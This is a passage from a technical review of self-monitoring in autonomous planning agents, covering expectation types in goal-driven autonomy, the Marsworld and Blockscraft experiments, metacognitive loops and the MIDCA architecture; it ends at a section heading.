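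However, Schmill and colleagues also write that people often notice a system's failures as easily as they notice their own plans going wrong. If so, a person watching may be better placed than the machine to notice a failure. The lost satellite is also an awkward example, because its operators presumably realised that they had lost contact. The satellite's advantage was that it could still act when they could no longer send it commands, rather than that it alone could notice the problem.

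*A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning* (Anderson and Oates, 2007) gives a definition that makes the options easier to compare. Component X monitors and controls component Y if information about Y's state flows to X and control information flows from X to Y. X and Y can be the same component or different ones, so the definition covers an agent that checks itself, a person with a stop button and a separate safety computer.

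*AWDRAT* (Shrobe, Laddaga and colleagues, 2007) describes a software monitor that engineers can add to an existing program to protect it against compromise, for example by an attacker. The monitor checks whether the program behaves as its designers intended, and supports diagnosis and recovery. Shrobe and colleagues write that it makes the program "appear to be self-aware", although the underlying program gains no new ability to judge itself.

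A compromised agent is probably the clearest case for a separate monitor. An attacker who controls a program may also control what it reports about itself, so its report that all is well is weak evidence. Ordinary faults can cause a smaller version of the same problem. A planner with a wrong fuel rate will use that rate both to choose the route and to judge whether it can finish. A monitor with its own estimate, for instance from the records of other rovers, may avoid the mistake. The benefit depends on the monitor being independent, since two components that read the same broken gauge will make the same error. A monitor can also have faults that the agent does not.

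An outside monitor is at a disadvantage when it doesn't know what the agent is trying to do. A rover that turns away from its beacon looks the same from outside whether it is avoiding a crater it has just seen or its steering has failed. To distinguish the two, the monitor needs the rover's current plan and the expectations that go with it, but if the rover keeps changing its plan, only the rover has the latest version. Fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or a no-go area, are easier to monitor because the monitor can enforce them without knowing the plan. Ghallab and colleagues recommend a similar division for applications with critical safety constraints, in which designers confine those constraints to specific components and build the components with methods for proving safety properties.

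The dispute between self-assessment and outside monitoring is partly about where to draw the agent's boundary. Sifakis divides an agent's environment into the World and the Self, which includes the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge. On this view, a safety computer bolted to a robot is part of the robot's Self, so the robot is monitoring itself. An engineer looking at the circuit diagram would see one computer monitoring another. The label matters less than whether the monitor shares the planner's faults, has the information it needs, and is close enough to intervene.

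An agent's access to its own internal state does not give it special knowledge of everything that can go wrong. Ghallab and colleagues report that engineers have successfully used model-based diagnosis, which infers faults from a model of how a system works, on the Deep Space One probe. But these techniques diagnose only a machine's internal state, and Ghallab and colleagues write that it is very hard to extend them to the machine's interactions with its surroundings. An agent may therefore be well placed to detect a failing battery but no better placed than a bystander to notice that it is delivering parcels to the wrong house.

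### What the checking costs

Monitoring takes up sensors, energy and computing time that the agent could use for its task. Some of the conditions to check follow from the action model, but Ghallab and colleagues warn that there may be "an overwhelming number" of them. Designers have to specify the others separately, including the effects of outside events and whether the agent itself is working properly.

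More checks also mean more false alarms. Cox reports from early experiments that it is quite difficult to separate true problems from minor discrepancies. Suppose an agent checks 200 conditions after every action, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm per action is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the agent stopped to replan each time, it would interrupt itself needlessly about once every five or six actions.

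Ghallab and colleagues want agents to focus their attention by weighing gains against losses. They already apply this principle to planning, where an agent should leave its plan incomplete if it would lose less from possible mistakes than from preparing thoroughly. A simple version for monitoring would be to check a condition when p × L > c, where p is the probability that the condition has failed, L is the loss that early detection would prevent, and c is the loss from checking, including from false alarms. Reading a fuel gauge easily passes this test, while stopping every few metres to inspect the wheels probably does not.

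However, nobody has an estimate of p for an unanticipated condition, and often nobody has thought of the condition at all. The objection therefore faces the same problem that motivates self-assessment. If designers cannot list every contingency when they write the plan, it is unclear why they could list the right conditions to monitor.

The best reply is that many different causes produce the same symptom. A vehicle that checks whether it is moving forward will detect an invisible fence, deep mud, a broken axle and an empty tank without a separate provision for each. Detecting trouble therefore takes fewer provisions than repairing it, which is probably the main reason to think self-assessment is feasible when complete planning is not. The advantage disappears when a failure affects nothing the agent measures, as with the vehicle that has no humidity sensor. A progress check can also raise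 a false alarm at every red light unless the agent knows it is supposed to be stopped.

### Which conclusion the premises support

The safest conclusion is that something must monitor an agent that does varied work in an open environment. This conclusion rests only on two premises, that designers cannot prepare an agent for every situation and that plans and controllers depend on assumptions they do not check. It does not require the doubtful claim about replanning. NSF took a position close to this in 2023, when it asked for better ways to monitor deployed systems for unexpected hazards and anomalous behaviour. The call did not specify whether the system itself, a separate program or a person should do the monitoring.

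A stronger conclusion, that the agent must take part in the assessment, holds in two common situations. One is when nobody else can intervene in time, because the agent is under water or the danger develops in half a second. Avoiding collisions, for example, is one of Sifakis's invariant goals, which the car itself has to monitor and enforce continuously. The other is when the monitor cannot judge the agent's behaviour without knowing its current plan. The agent then has to supply the plan, its expectations and any doubts it has computed, even if another component makes the final judgement. Neither situation applies to a warehouse robot with a supervisor and a fixed set of rules, for which an outside monitor may be enough.

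These premises do not show that an agent's self-assessment is enough on its own. Israelsen and colleagues, among the strongest advocates of self-assessment, concede that it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment is correct. Sifakis thinks safety-critical tasks call for a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous operation, and says that AI components cannot currently achieve this. If he is right, a self-assessment built from the same kind of component is unlikely to achieve it either. NSF's list of silent failures also includes systems that competently achieve unintended objectives. Like the robot that blocked the fire exit, such a system may have little sign that anything is wrong.

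Few of the researchers behind the argument ask for that much independence. Anderson and Perlis include asking for help among the things an agent should do when it notices trouble, which assumes there is someone to ask. Anderson and colleagues want systems to depend less on their designers. Cox goes furthest, since he wants agents to find problems and set new goals without waiting for directions, but he also wants them to be able to explain those goals to people. A design that follows from the argument would have the agent compare its progress with its plan and report what it finds, while a separate component, with its own sensors where possible, enforces the limits that must hold under any plan.

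## Expectations: how a planning agent computes its boundaries

An agent that compares its progress with its plan has to decide which predictions to compare, because the plan and the action model predict much that has no bearing on the task. According to Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila's *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, an agent whose expectations are too narrow misses a discrepancy and keeps pursuing a goal it will not reach. If the expectations are too general, it may reconsider its goals unnecessarily. Researchers on goal reasoning have defined five main forms of expectation, and each puts the boundary of the plan in a different place.

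Suppose a rover stands at beacon A with a charged igniter. It has to light A, drive to beacon B and light that too. Its plan has three actions:

1. Light A. The rover must be at A with a charged igniter. Afterwards A is lit.
2. Drive to B. The rover must be at A and the road must be clear. Afterwards it is at B and no longer at A.
3. Light B. The rover must be at B with a charged igniter. Afterwards B is lit.

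Let pre(a) be the preconditions of action a, add(a) the facts it makes true, and del(a) the facts it makes false. Applying a to a set of facts s gives apply(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). The rover has just lit A and is about to check whether anything has gone wrong.

### Five forms of expectation

With immediate expectations, the agent checks only the preconditions of the next action, pre(aᵢ₊₁). The rover checks that it is at A and that the road is clear before driving off. If the igniter has lost its charge, the rover won't find out until it reaches B, and it will never find out if A goes out behind it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use a slightly wider definition that includes the effects of the action just completed, so their rover would also check once that A is lit. Immediate expectations take little computation, since the agent looks at only one or two actions however long the plan is,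 and they raise few needless alarms. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila consider them sufficient in simple environments with little or no interference.

An agent can also apply immediate expectations to larger tasks. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a task into smaller ones until it reaches single actions, and the larger tasks have their own conditions. In a strategy game that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe, an army unit only has to be in a region to move out of it, but its task may also require the player to control that region. The player loses control when an enemy unit enters. An agent that checks only the conditions for the unit's next move will carry on and discover the problem after committing to moves it could have avoided.

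State expectations are the whole predicted state. The agent starts from the initial state s₀, computes sᵢ = apply(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) after each action, and compares all of sᵢ with what it observes. The rover would notice a dead igniter, a blocked road or an unlit beacon A, but it would also raise an alarm over mud it was never going to drive through. This form requires the most sensing and produces the most needless alarms. It is also perhaps the most common in the goal-reasoning literature, including the early papers on goal-driven autonomy.

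*Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila, 2015) proposed a way to check the plan's whole trajectory without comparing the complete state, and tested it on two domains from the GDA literature. The method uses informed expectations, which are the accumulated effects of the agent's own actions. They are calculated like state expectations but start from the empty set, with inf₀ = ∅ and infᵢ = apply(infᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). After lighting A the rover expects {A lit}, and after driving it expects {A lit, at B}, so mud elsewhere on the map no longer matters. Reviewing the experiments up to 2019, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that agents with informed expectations achieved all their goals with less sensing than agents with state expectations.

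Informed expectations omit anything the rover will need but has not yet changed. The igniter's charge and the state of the road are not effects of lighting A, so the rover checks neither. The rover can also raise a needless alarm over an effect it no longer needs. If it had opened a gate and driven through, it would treat the wind shutting the gate as a discrepancy, even if it never had to come back that way.

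Regression expectations run in the opposite direction, from the end of the plan to the present. If the goals G are known, the calculation starts from regₙ = G, and each step back removes the facts that an action supplies and adds the ones it requires:

regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ)

For the rover, reg₃ is {A lit, B lit}. Before lighting B, the rover needs {A lit, at B, igniter charged}, and before driving, it needs {A lit, igniter charged, at A, road clear}. Each set is the smallest that is sufficient, because if the rover doesn't check one of these facts, it may miss something that will stop a later action or leave a goal unachieved.

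An agent doesn't always know the goals. A user may give it a plan without explaining the plan's purpose, and an HTN planner receives tasks, which need not correspond to particular facts about the final state. The agent can still regress from regₙ = ∅, but it then checks only that it can execute the remaining actions. The rover would check the road and the igniter but ignore beacon A, because no later action requires A to be lit. In the literature, "goal regression" means the version with goals, and "regression" means the version without them.

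Neither version produces needless alarms about the current plan, but if the rover has to replan, the requirements listed by either version may no longer apply. The effects the rover has accumulated, though, still record what it has achieved. Regression also ignores deviations that do not threaten the rest of the plan, such as wasted fuel.

Goldilocks expectations combine informed and regression expectations. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila designed them in 2018 for agents that know the plan but not the goals. The agent first accumulates effects to the end of the plan, which for the rover gives {A lit, at B, B lit}. It then treats this set as the goal and regresses from it. The goals must be among the plan's effects, unless they were already true at the start, so the rover again checks that A is lit. But the set can also include by-products, so the agent protects those along with the goals. Here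 it would require the rover to end at B, even if the user cared only about the beacons.

In 2020 Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila changed the definition for numerical quantities. If an agent subtracts four units of fuel going forward through the plan and adds four going back, it ends up with the number it started with and learns nothing about what the plan needs. The numerical version is therefore a pair, goldᵢ = (infᵢ, regᵢ), and the agent checks both. The agent can still raise an alarm over an effect that has served its purpose, as an agent with informed expectations would.

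For a plan of n actions with at most m preconditions or effects each, computing informed, regression or goldilocks expectations takes time proportional to n × m at worst, which is little time compared with planning. All five forms of expectation leave out variables missing from the action model, and none covers the agent's own reasoning.

### Fuel as a range

Exact expectations work for things an agent can count. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila describe a strategy-game agent that orders 10 archers and expects 10 to appear. If only 7 do, it forms the goal of producing 3 more. Fuel use is harder to predict exactly because it varies with traffic, terrain and wind, so a rover that expected to have exactly 7 units left would find a discrepancy after almost every move. Wilson, McMahon and Aha had met this problem with an autonomous underwater vehicle and replaced precise predictions with upper and lower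 bounds.

Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila also use ranges. Their rover is the one from the earlier example, with 10 units of fuel and four moves of 0.9 to 1.1 units each. To update the informed expectation, the rover subtracts the highest possible consumption from the lower bound and the lowest possible consumption from the upper bound:

[10, 10] → [8.9, 9.1] → [7.8, 8.2] → [6.7, 7.3]

The last range is the informed expectation after three moves, while the regression expectation is at least 1.1 units, enough for the final move.

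If the gauge reads 7.0, both expectations hold. The rover has used an average of 1 unit per move and can continue.

If it reads 5.0, as in the earlier example, the rover has violated only the informed expectation. The rover could not determine from that expectation alone whether the plan was still feasible, but with both expectations it can choose between stopping for a repair and lighting the beacon first.

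A reading of 0.8 violates both expectations. The rover's final move uses at least 0.9 in the model, so the rover needs more fuel or another goal. A reading of 1.0 would also violate both, but the move might still succeed, because the regression expectation requires enough fuel for the worst case. For numerical quantities, a violated regression expectation therefore means only that the plan is no longer guaranteed to succeed.

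The informed expectation also has an upper bound. A reading of 9.0 after three moves would be favorable to the plan, and regression would not flag it. But it might also mean that the gauge has stuck or that the wheels have been spinning in place, so the rover has reason to investigate.

The regressed requirement should grow with the number of moves left, to 2.2 units for two moves, 3.3 for three and so on. Read literally, the formal rule in the 2020 paper keeps it at 1.1 however many moves are left, because whenever an action has a precondition on fuel, the rule replaces the value regressed so far with that precondition. A rover with 1.5 units and three moves to go would pass the check. The agent has to instead add 1.1 for each move to the requirement that applies after it. The simulated rovers probably did add up the requirement this way, since Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila write that agents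 with regression expectations noticed damage once they no longer had enough fuel to complete the plan.

The informed range widens by 0.2 with each move, so on a long trip it can become wide enough to hide a fault. Suppose a rover with a larger tank burns exactly 1 unit on each of its first 10 moves, then suffers damage and burns 1.2 per move. Its total consumption exceeds the model's upper limit only on the eleventh move after the damage. Comparing each move with the range for a single move would reveal the fault at once, because 1.2 is more than 1.1, but the rover would need an accurate reading before and after every move.

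### What a satisfied expectation guarantees

*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* formalizes the earlier result that the rest of a plan will achieve its goals if everything it requires holds now. Let π be a plan that takes the agent from the initial state S₀ to the goals G with the available actions A, and let πₜ be the part of π that remains at time t. The theorem is that if the goal-regression expectation holds in the state Sₜ, then πₜ solves the problem (Sₜ, A, G).

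The proof works backwards from the end. Once the plan has finished, the regression expectation is G, so if it holds, there is nothing left to do. For an earlier time i, the proof shows that if the expectation for i holds and the agent executes one step, the expectation for i + 1 will hold. The same argument applies to each remaining step until the agent reaches G.

Each of those steps uses the action model to work out the next state. The theorem therefore assumes that the model is correct, that the agent has observed its present state correctly, and that only the agent's own actions change the world from then on. A satisfied regression expectation guarantees the plan under those assumptions, but does not show how likely they are to hold. If a rock later falls on the road, the guarantee lapses and the agent has to check again.

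Goldilocks expectations are therefore also useful for more than saving fuel, because the agent can use the informed half to test the assumptions that the regression half needs. At 5.0 units, the rover satisfies the theorem's condition but has reason to doubt the model behind it, so a cautious agent would re-estimate its consumption and recompute the regression.

Informed expectations come with a weaker guarantee. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, if the agent reaches the end of its plan and its informed expectations hold, it has achieved its goals, unless a goal was already true at the start. This doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach the end. In *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) make the stronger claim that whenever the informed expectations hold, the goal-regression expectations hold as well. The rover at beacon A is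 a counterexample. If its igniter loses its charge just after the rover lights A, the informed expectation {A lit} still holds, but the rover can no longer light B. The claim would be true if every fact the agent had not affected stayed as it was at the start, which is an odd assumption for a changing environment.

### Marsworld and Blockscraft

The 2020 experiments by Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila tested the numerical versions of immediate, informed, regression, goal-regression and goldilocks expectations in two simulated worlds, with 200 trials in each. The agents differed only in their expectations. They all used the same planner and responded to every discrepancy by generating a goal and planning again from the current state.

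In Marsworld, a rover has to light three beacons placed at random on a 10 × 10 grid. It has one fuel reserve for moving and another for lighting beacons. After each action, the rover has a 5% chance of being damaged, which makes it use more fuel per action until it repairs itself, and a 5% chance of losing some of its beacon fuel. A trial fails if the rover tries an action whose preconditions are not met.

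In Blockscraft, the agent has to collect all the blocks of one colour from a red, a blue and a yellow tower. It can take only the top block of a tower, and its depot can hold only a limited mass. When it plans, it knows the range of possible masses but not the mass of each block. The total mass of any one tower is below the limit, so the plan would always succeed if the agent were alone. But after each action there is an 8% chance that another actor takes a block from the towers for itself, and a 2% chance that it puts one in the agent's depot. The agent can take blocks back from the other actor and throw out blocks it doesn't want. A trial fails if the agent ends with too much mass or tries to take a block that is no longer there.

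| Expectations | Failures in Marsworld | Failures in Blockscraft | Fuel used in Marsworld | Mass collected in Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | none | about 70% | lower | highest |
| Informed | 27% | 29% | lower | lowest |
| Regression, no goals | none | about 70% | highest | highest |
| Goal regression | none | none | highest | intermediate |
| Goldilocks | none | none | lower | lowest |

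Less mass is better here, since any excess is blocks the agent did not need. One sentence in the paper lists informed expectations among those with the highest mass, but this must be a slip for "immediate", because the surrounding text and the explanation both give informed expectations the lowest mass. A later passage on trade-offs also attributes frequent excess mass to informed expectations. That contradicts the results, in which agents using informed expectations failed because they reached for blocks the other actor had taken.

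In Marsworld, the informed agents tried to light beacons without fuel for the same reason the rover failed with its discharged igniter. Under the formal definition, an informed expectation includes a quantity only after one of the agent's actions has changed it, so an agent would not track beacon fuel until it had lit its first beacon. Rough arithmetic supports this explanation. Two random squares on a 10 × 10 grid are 6.6 moves apart on average, and with a 5% risk per action, the chance of at least one loss in six or seven moves is about 26% to 30%.

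Regression had the opposite weakness. A damaged rover with regression or goal-regression expectations kept driving and burning extra fuel until it had too little left to complete its plan. It never failed a trial, because it always detected the problem before attempting an impossible action. In Blockscraft, regression without goals was much less successful than goal regression, because only the goal, and none of the remaining actions, required the depot to be below its limit.

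The results for immediate expectations are harder to interpret. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila define these expectations as the next action's preconditions, but they attribute the low fuel use in Marsworld to agents monitoring the effects of actions, and the high failure rate in Blockscraft to agents not monitoring them. The wider 2019 definition would fit the explanation for Marsworld but not Blockscraft. The Blockscraft failure rate is also surprisingly high for an event with a 2% chance per action. Trials would need about 60 actions each for 70% of them to have even one unwanted block, so the trials must have been long or something else must have contributed.

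None of this affects the comparison between informed expectations, goal regression and goldilocks, where the mechanism is clear and the differences are large. With 200 trials, a failure rate of 27% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and zero failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The choice of disturbances is a more important limit. Each one changed a quantity that at least one form of expectation covered, and the agent always had a remedy, such as repairing itself or throwing out a block. The experiments therefore show which agents notice damage that the action model can represent, but not how often a real rover's trouble is of that kind.

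### Random outcomes and actions that take time

So far each action has had one predicted outcome. In their 2018 work on goldilocks expectations, Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila considered actions with several possible outcomes, where the agent follows a policy. The policy's possible futures from the current state form a tree. A fact may be necessary on some branches and irrelevant on others, so the agent weights each expectation. A fact needed on one of two equally likely branches has a weight of 0.5. The agent reports a discrepancy only if the observed value would rule out more than half of the remaining branches.

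This reduces needless alarms, but the threshold is a matter of judgement. Ignoring a 40% chance of failure may be sensible for an agent stacking blocks but reckless for one carrying passengers. Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila also assume, when computing the weights, that every outcome of an action is equally likely, and they leave the use of known probabilities for future work.

The test was a blocks world with an arsonist. The agent had to build a tower of 10 blocks while the arsonist set blocks on fire, and every attempt to stack a block had an even chance of knocking the whole tower over. The cost of a trial was the number of actions during which a block was burning, summed over all blocks. Agents with immediate or regression expectations failed almost every time. They could not tell whether the tower had fallen, so they went through the building steps once and stopped, and the chance of that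 many successful stackings in a row is well under 1%. Their costs were low because they finished before many blocks had caught fire, so the cost figures are misleading without the failure rates. Goldilocks agents never failed. Informed agents also built their towers, but at by far the highest cost, because they let blocks burn until they needed them.

Real actions also take time, and several may be under way at once. *Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* adapts informed, regression and goldilocks expectations to this case by attaching them to moments in time instead of to actions. In its example, the rover drives north and east simultaneously for two time steps, moving diagonally across the grid. Each movement uses 0.9 to 1.1 units per step. The rover should have between 7.8 and 8.2 of its 10 units left after one step, when both movements are half finished,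 and between 5.6 and 6.4 after two. An agent whose expectations applied only to completed actions would have nothing to check after the first step.

To compute the informed version, the agent keeps a function of time for each quantity. When an action starts at time t₁, the agent adds the action's effect, counted from t₁. When the action ends at t₂, the agent subtracts the same effect, counted from t₂, so the total stops changing. With a constant rate of change r, the action's contribution is r(t − t₁) − r(t − t₂) = r(t₂ − t₁), the rate times the duration. This cancellation works only for constant rates. If an action's effect grew with the square of time, the expectation would keep changing after the action had ended.

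The experiments repeated Marsworld with continuous movement and a 2% chance of damage per time step, again over 200 trials. Informed expectations failed in 27% of trials, and the other forms never failed. The 2020 figure was also 27%, even though the world and the rate of damage were different, so it would be unwise to count the new result as independent confirmation. Goldilocks agents now used the least fuel. The paper's explanation is that they noticed mud and took a better route, but its description of the test world doesn't mention mud.

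The other test used a surveillance camera that could turn and zoom at the same time, with both movements drawing on one energy supply. It had to keep a moving object in view, as large as possible. Damage could make its movements use more energy until it detected the damage and repaired itself. All the agents tracked the object successfully, so self-monitoring affected only their energy use, which was highest with regression expectations, lower with immediate and informed expectations, and lowest with goldilocks expectations.

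### When each check has a price

These experiments assume that observation uses no resources, but a physical agent needs power and time to observe, and may have to travel to do so. *Informed Expectations to Guide GDA Agents in Partially Observable Environments* (Dannenhauer, Munoz-Avila and Cox, 2016) added these costs to work on goal-driven autonomy, and the same researchers gave a fuller treatment in 2020. Each fact has its own sensing action with its own cost. The agent must achieve a goal, verify each action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards, and minimize the total sensing cost.

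This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof turns an ordinary planning problem into a sensing problem by giving every action one extra effect that costs 1 to verify and making all other sensing free. The total cost of sensing then equals the number of actions, so an agent that could minimise it could also find the shortest plan, a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard. A practical agent will therefore have to use a rule of thumb to decide what to check.

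In Dannenhauer and colleagues' version of Marsworld, the agent sends a signal by activating enough beacons, fires or flares, any of which may fail after the agent has moved on. It can see its own square and the four next to it at no cost, but checking anything further away has a cost of 1. In their Blockscraft, the agent builds a tower of 10 blocks while other agents remove some of them. It can see the top two blocks of each tower at no cost, but inspecting each block below them has a cost of 1.

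At first the agents stopped as soon as they believed they had finished. Over 1,000 random scenarios in each world, those with immediate expectations failed to achieve most of their goals, because beacons had gone out or blocks had disappeared where they were not looking. Agents with informed expectations achieved all their goals. Agents that checked everything they had ever seen, an approach similar to state expectations, also achieved all their goals, but checking took them considerably more effort. Goal regression was not tested, because the agents could not see enough of these worlds to make a complete plan from which to regress.

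Dannenhauer and colleagues then let the agents verify the goal whenever they believed they had reached it, and keep working if they were wrong. Every agent now achieved all its goals, so the remaining question was how often to check the informed expectations. Between those checks, the agents still used immediate expectations. The figures show the amount of sensing as a percentage of the maximum possible, averaged over another 1,000 scenarios per world.

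| Informed expectations checked | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| after every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| every 2 actions | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| every 10 actions | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| only on apparent completion | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Checking every five actions took the least work in both worlds. An agent that checks more often mostly confirms that nothing has changed, while one that checks less often tends to discover at the end that part of its work has been undone, and must then repair it and verify the goal again. Checking after every action was the most predictable, however, because the amount of work varied least from one scenario to the next.

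The best interval between checks depends on how quickly the surroundings change, and Dannenhauer and colleagues expect faster change to require more frequent checks. They also suggest making the probability of checking a fact depend on how long ago the agent last checked it. However, their figures count only the resources used for sensing, and in both worlds the agent could make up for any loss. A rover leaking fuel may not be able to make up for a delay of five actions, so it would have to weigh the resources needed to check the gauge against the fuel it could lose before the next check.

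## Monitoring the agent's own reasoning

An agent computes its expectations from a plan, so if its planner finds no plan, the agent has no expectations to compare with the world. The agent then achieves nothing, even if its surroundings are exactly as they should be. To detect such failures, it needs metacognition, which monitors and controls its reasoning rather than its actions.

An agent can also carry out a plan perfectly when the reasoning behind it is mistaken. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that moves trains on request. A user told it to send the Boston train to New York. More than one train was at Boston, so the program picked one and sent it. When the user said no and repeated the request, the original program, TRAINS-96, sent the same train again because it had misunderstood which train the user meant. An improved version noticed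 the contradiction and took it as a sign that its choice might be wrong. It sent a different train or, if there was no other at Boston, asked the user for the train's name.

Cox's 2014 project report, *Goal-Driven Autonomy and Robust Architecture for Long-Duration Missions*, sorts the causes of failure into knowledge, goals, strategies and input from the environment. Each can be missing or wrong, and the agent can also select badly among the ones it has. Most of these failures lie inside the agent. When it selects badly, for example, it may know a fact but fail to retrieve it, or receive the right information but not attend to it.

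The report includes an experiment with T-REX, control software that has run on underwater vehicles. Each T-REX planning component has fixed settings for how far ahead it plans and how long it may take. When the two settings added up to less than 9 or more than 17, the agent achieved two goals, but in between it achieved only one. With low settings, the planner mostly reacted to events, which was enough. With high settings, it had time to explore its options fully. In between, it started comparing plans but ran out of time before finishing the right one. The agent might notice that it had missed a goal, but nothing in its surroundings would show that the settings were the cause. The researchers found the pattern by running scripts by hand, and wanted a metacognitive layer to learn it later.

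### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis call their general remedy the metacognitive loop, in which the agent notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response into place. An anomaly is any departure from what the agent expected of its actions or its performance. Anderson and colleagues argue that monitoring performance is easier than monitoring the world, because the world is too large to model and no one can tell in advance which changes will matter. The agent is comparatively small, and its designers know which measures of performance to watch.

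They tested the loop on a program that uses Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards which action to take in each state. The program stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and updates it after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α determines how much one experience changes the stored value, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The learner usually took the action with the highest value, but took a random one 5% of the time to explore.

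The learner moved around an 8 × 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards and let the learner take 10,000 more. They tried 22 such changes, 20 times each. They measured performance as the average reward per action divided by the best possible average.

A standard Q-learner eventually adapts to a change, but it performed worse after larger changes. In the hardest case, the value of one corner changed from 10 points to -10, and the value of the opposite corner changed from -10 to 10. The learner had learned to avoid the corner that now held the reward, so it could find the reward only by chance. The researchers then added several versions of the loop.

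| Learner | What it does when rewards change | Average performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | keeps learning as before | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | starts again after three unexpected rewards in a row | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | also reacts to long waits and falling averages | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | takes 80% random actions for 2,000 turns | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | starts at 80% random actions and reduces the share | 0.526 |
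| Graded loop | estimates how serious the change is, then starts again or explores | 0.567 |

The best version improved on the standard learner by about 7% on average, with large gains after drastic changes, but the simpler versions did slightly worse than the standard learner after mild ones. When the researchers swapped rewards of 19 and 21, the simple loop discarded everything the learner knew, although none of its directions needed to change. The sensitive loop overreacted to minor variations and in some runs went through three or four sets of learned values. Exploration looks better over a longer period. In the last 2,000 actions, the learner with steady exploration scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the standard one.

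The researchers designed the graded loop after seeing how the others had done on the same 22 changes, so part of its advantage may come from fitting it to the test. They say monitoring improves performance when D × V > F × I, where D is the number of real problems detected, V the average benefit of responding to one, F the number of false alarms, and I the average loss from each. Monitoring also takes computing time, which this condition leaves out. They expect the loop to be especially important where an agent cannot keep exploring because a random action could be disastrous, but they did not test such a case.

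A later version separates the loop from the program it monitors. In *A Broad Vision for Intelligent Behavior*, Perlis, Cox and colleagues (2013) describe three linked networks of concepts: signs of trouble, kinds of failure and possible responses. When the host program violates an expectation, the loop matches the violation to a general sign of trouble, infers the likely kind of failure, and works down to a specific correction the host can carry out. Designers have to write only the outermost parts of the networks for each new host.

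The learner on the grid recovers by learning again, which works only if the learning process is sound. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) proposes a monitor that tracks whether learning is stable, controls whether the agent continues learning, and allows trust in the process to be restored after instability. The framework works with existing reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the paper reports supporting experiments. But such a monitor is useful only while an agent is learning, so it would not help one whose training ended before deployment.

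### INTRO and the search for a cause

The loop on the grid detects that something is wrong but doesn't explain why. Cox's research started from explanation. His earlier program Meta-AQUA reads short stories and tries to explain events that don't match its expectations. When its reasoning fails, it looks for the flaw in its knowledge and sets a goal to learn what was missing.

INTRO, the 2005 program that feeds a screaming monster, combined Meta-AQUA with a planner. Cox used the same explanation mechanism for a different purpose. INTRO tried to remove the cause of the scream rather than change its own knowledge so that the scream would no longer be surprising.

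However, INTRO cannot decide whether to change the world or to learn. Cox hard-coded it to change the world every time and left a proper decision process for future research. He thought such a process would be difficult because the agent would have to assess plans before making them. It might prefer feeding the monster because it can do that, but it would first have to judge that plan's prospects. To consider learning instead, it would have to think through the steps of a learning plan.

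INTRO was a small demonstration. Its world was a corridor of four squares, and the simulator did not feed its results back to the program's perception. But later programs kept its method of finding a cause and making its removal a goal.

### Two cycles in MIDCA

Cox, Perlis and others developed this method further in MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. In the first cycle, the agent perceives its surroundings, interprets them, checks whether it has achieved its goals, commits to a goal, plans and acts. The second cycle has the same structure, but in it the agent observes a record of the first cycle and acts by changing that cycle's goals, knowledge or methods.

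The record, or trace, alternates between mental states and reasoning steps: τ = ⟨m₀, r₁, m₁, r₂, …, rₙ, mₙ⟩. In the version described in *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021), a mental state lists the current goal, all pending goals, the current plan, the agent's model of the world, the discrepancies it has found, its explanations for them, and its last action. The reasoning steps include planning, explaining and choosing a goal.

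A metacognitive expectation states what a reasoning step should produce. It has three parts, the state before the step, the step itself, and the state after it. For planning, it is:

(a current goal in mᵢ₋₁, Plan, a plan in mᵢ)

The expectation fails if the agent had a goal and ran its planner but has no plan. This check is easy to compute and doesn't depend on the task, since every planner should return a plan. But it doesn't test whether the plan is good. A plan based on a wrong fuel rate would pass, and the agent would have to discover the error through its ordinary expectations once it started driving.

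In a 2016 demonstration, MIDCA's planner failed to produce a plan. The second cycle took the last step from the trace, compared it with the expectation that there would be a plan, and recorded an impasse. It then formed the goal that the planner should no longer be flawed, made a one-step plan to replace it, and swapped in another planner.

The researchers presented this as a worked scenario, without a success rate or a comparison with an agent that lacked the second cycle. They measured the first cycle, in which an agent built block towers while an arsonist set fires. The agent did best when it explained the fires and pursued the arsonist.

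The demonstration also left out the search for a cause, because the program mapped the impasse directly to the goal of fixing the planner. A planner can fail to find a plan because it is flawed, but also because the goal is impossible, and in that case a second planner will fail too. Cox and colleagues mention another remedy, changing the goal slightly to an easier one that serves the same purpose. The agent needs to know why the planner failed in order to choose between these remedies.

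### The gardener that learns about herbicide

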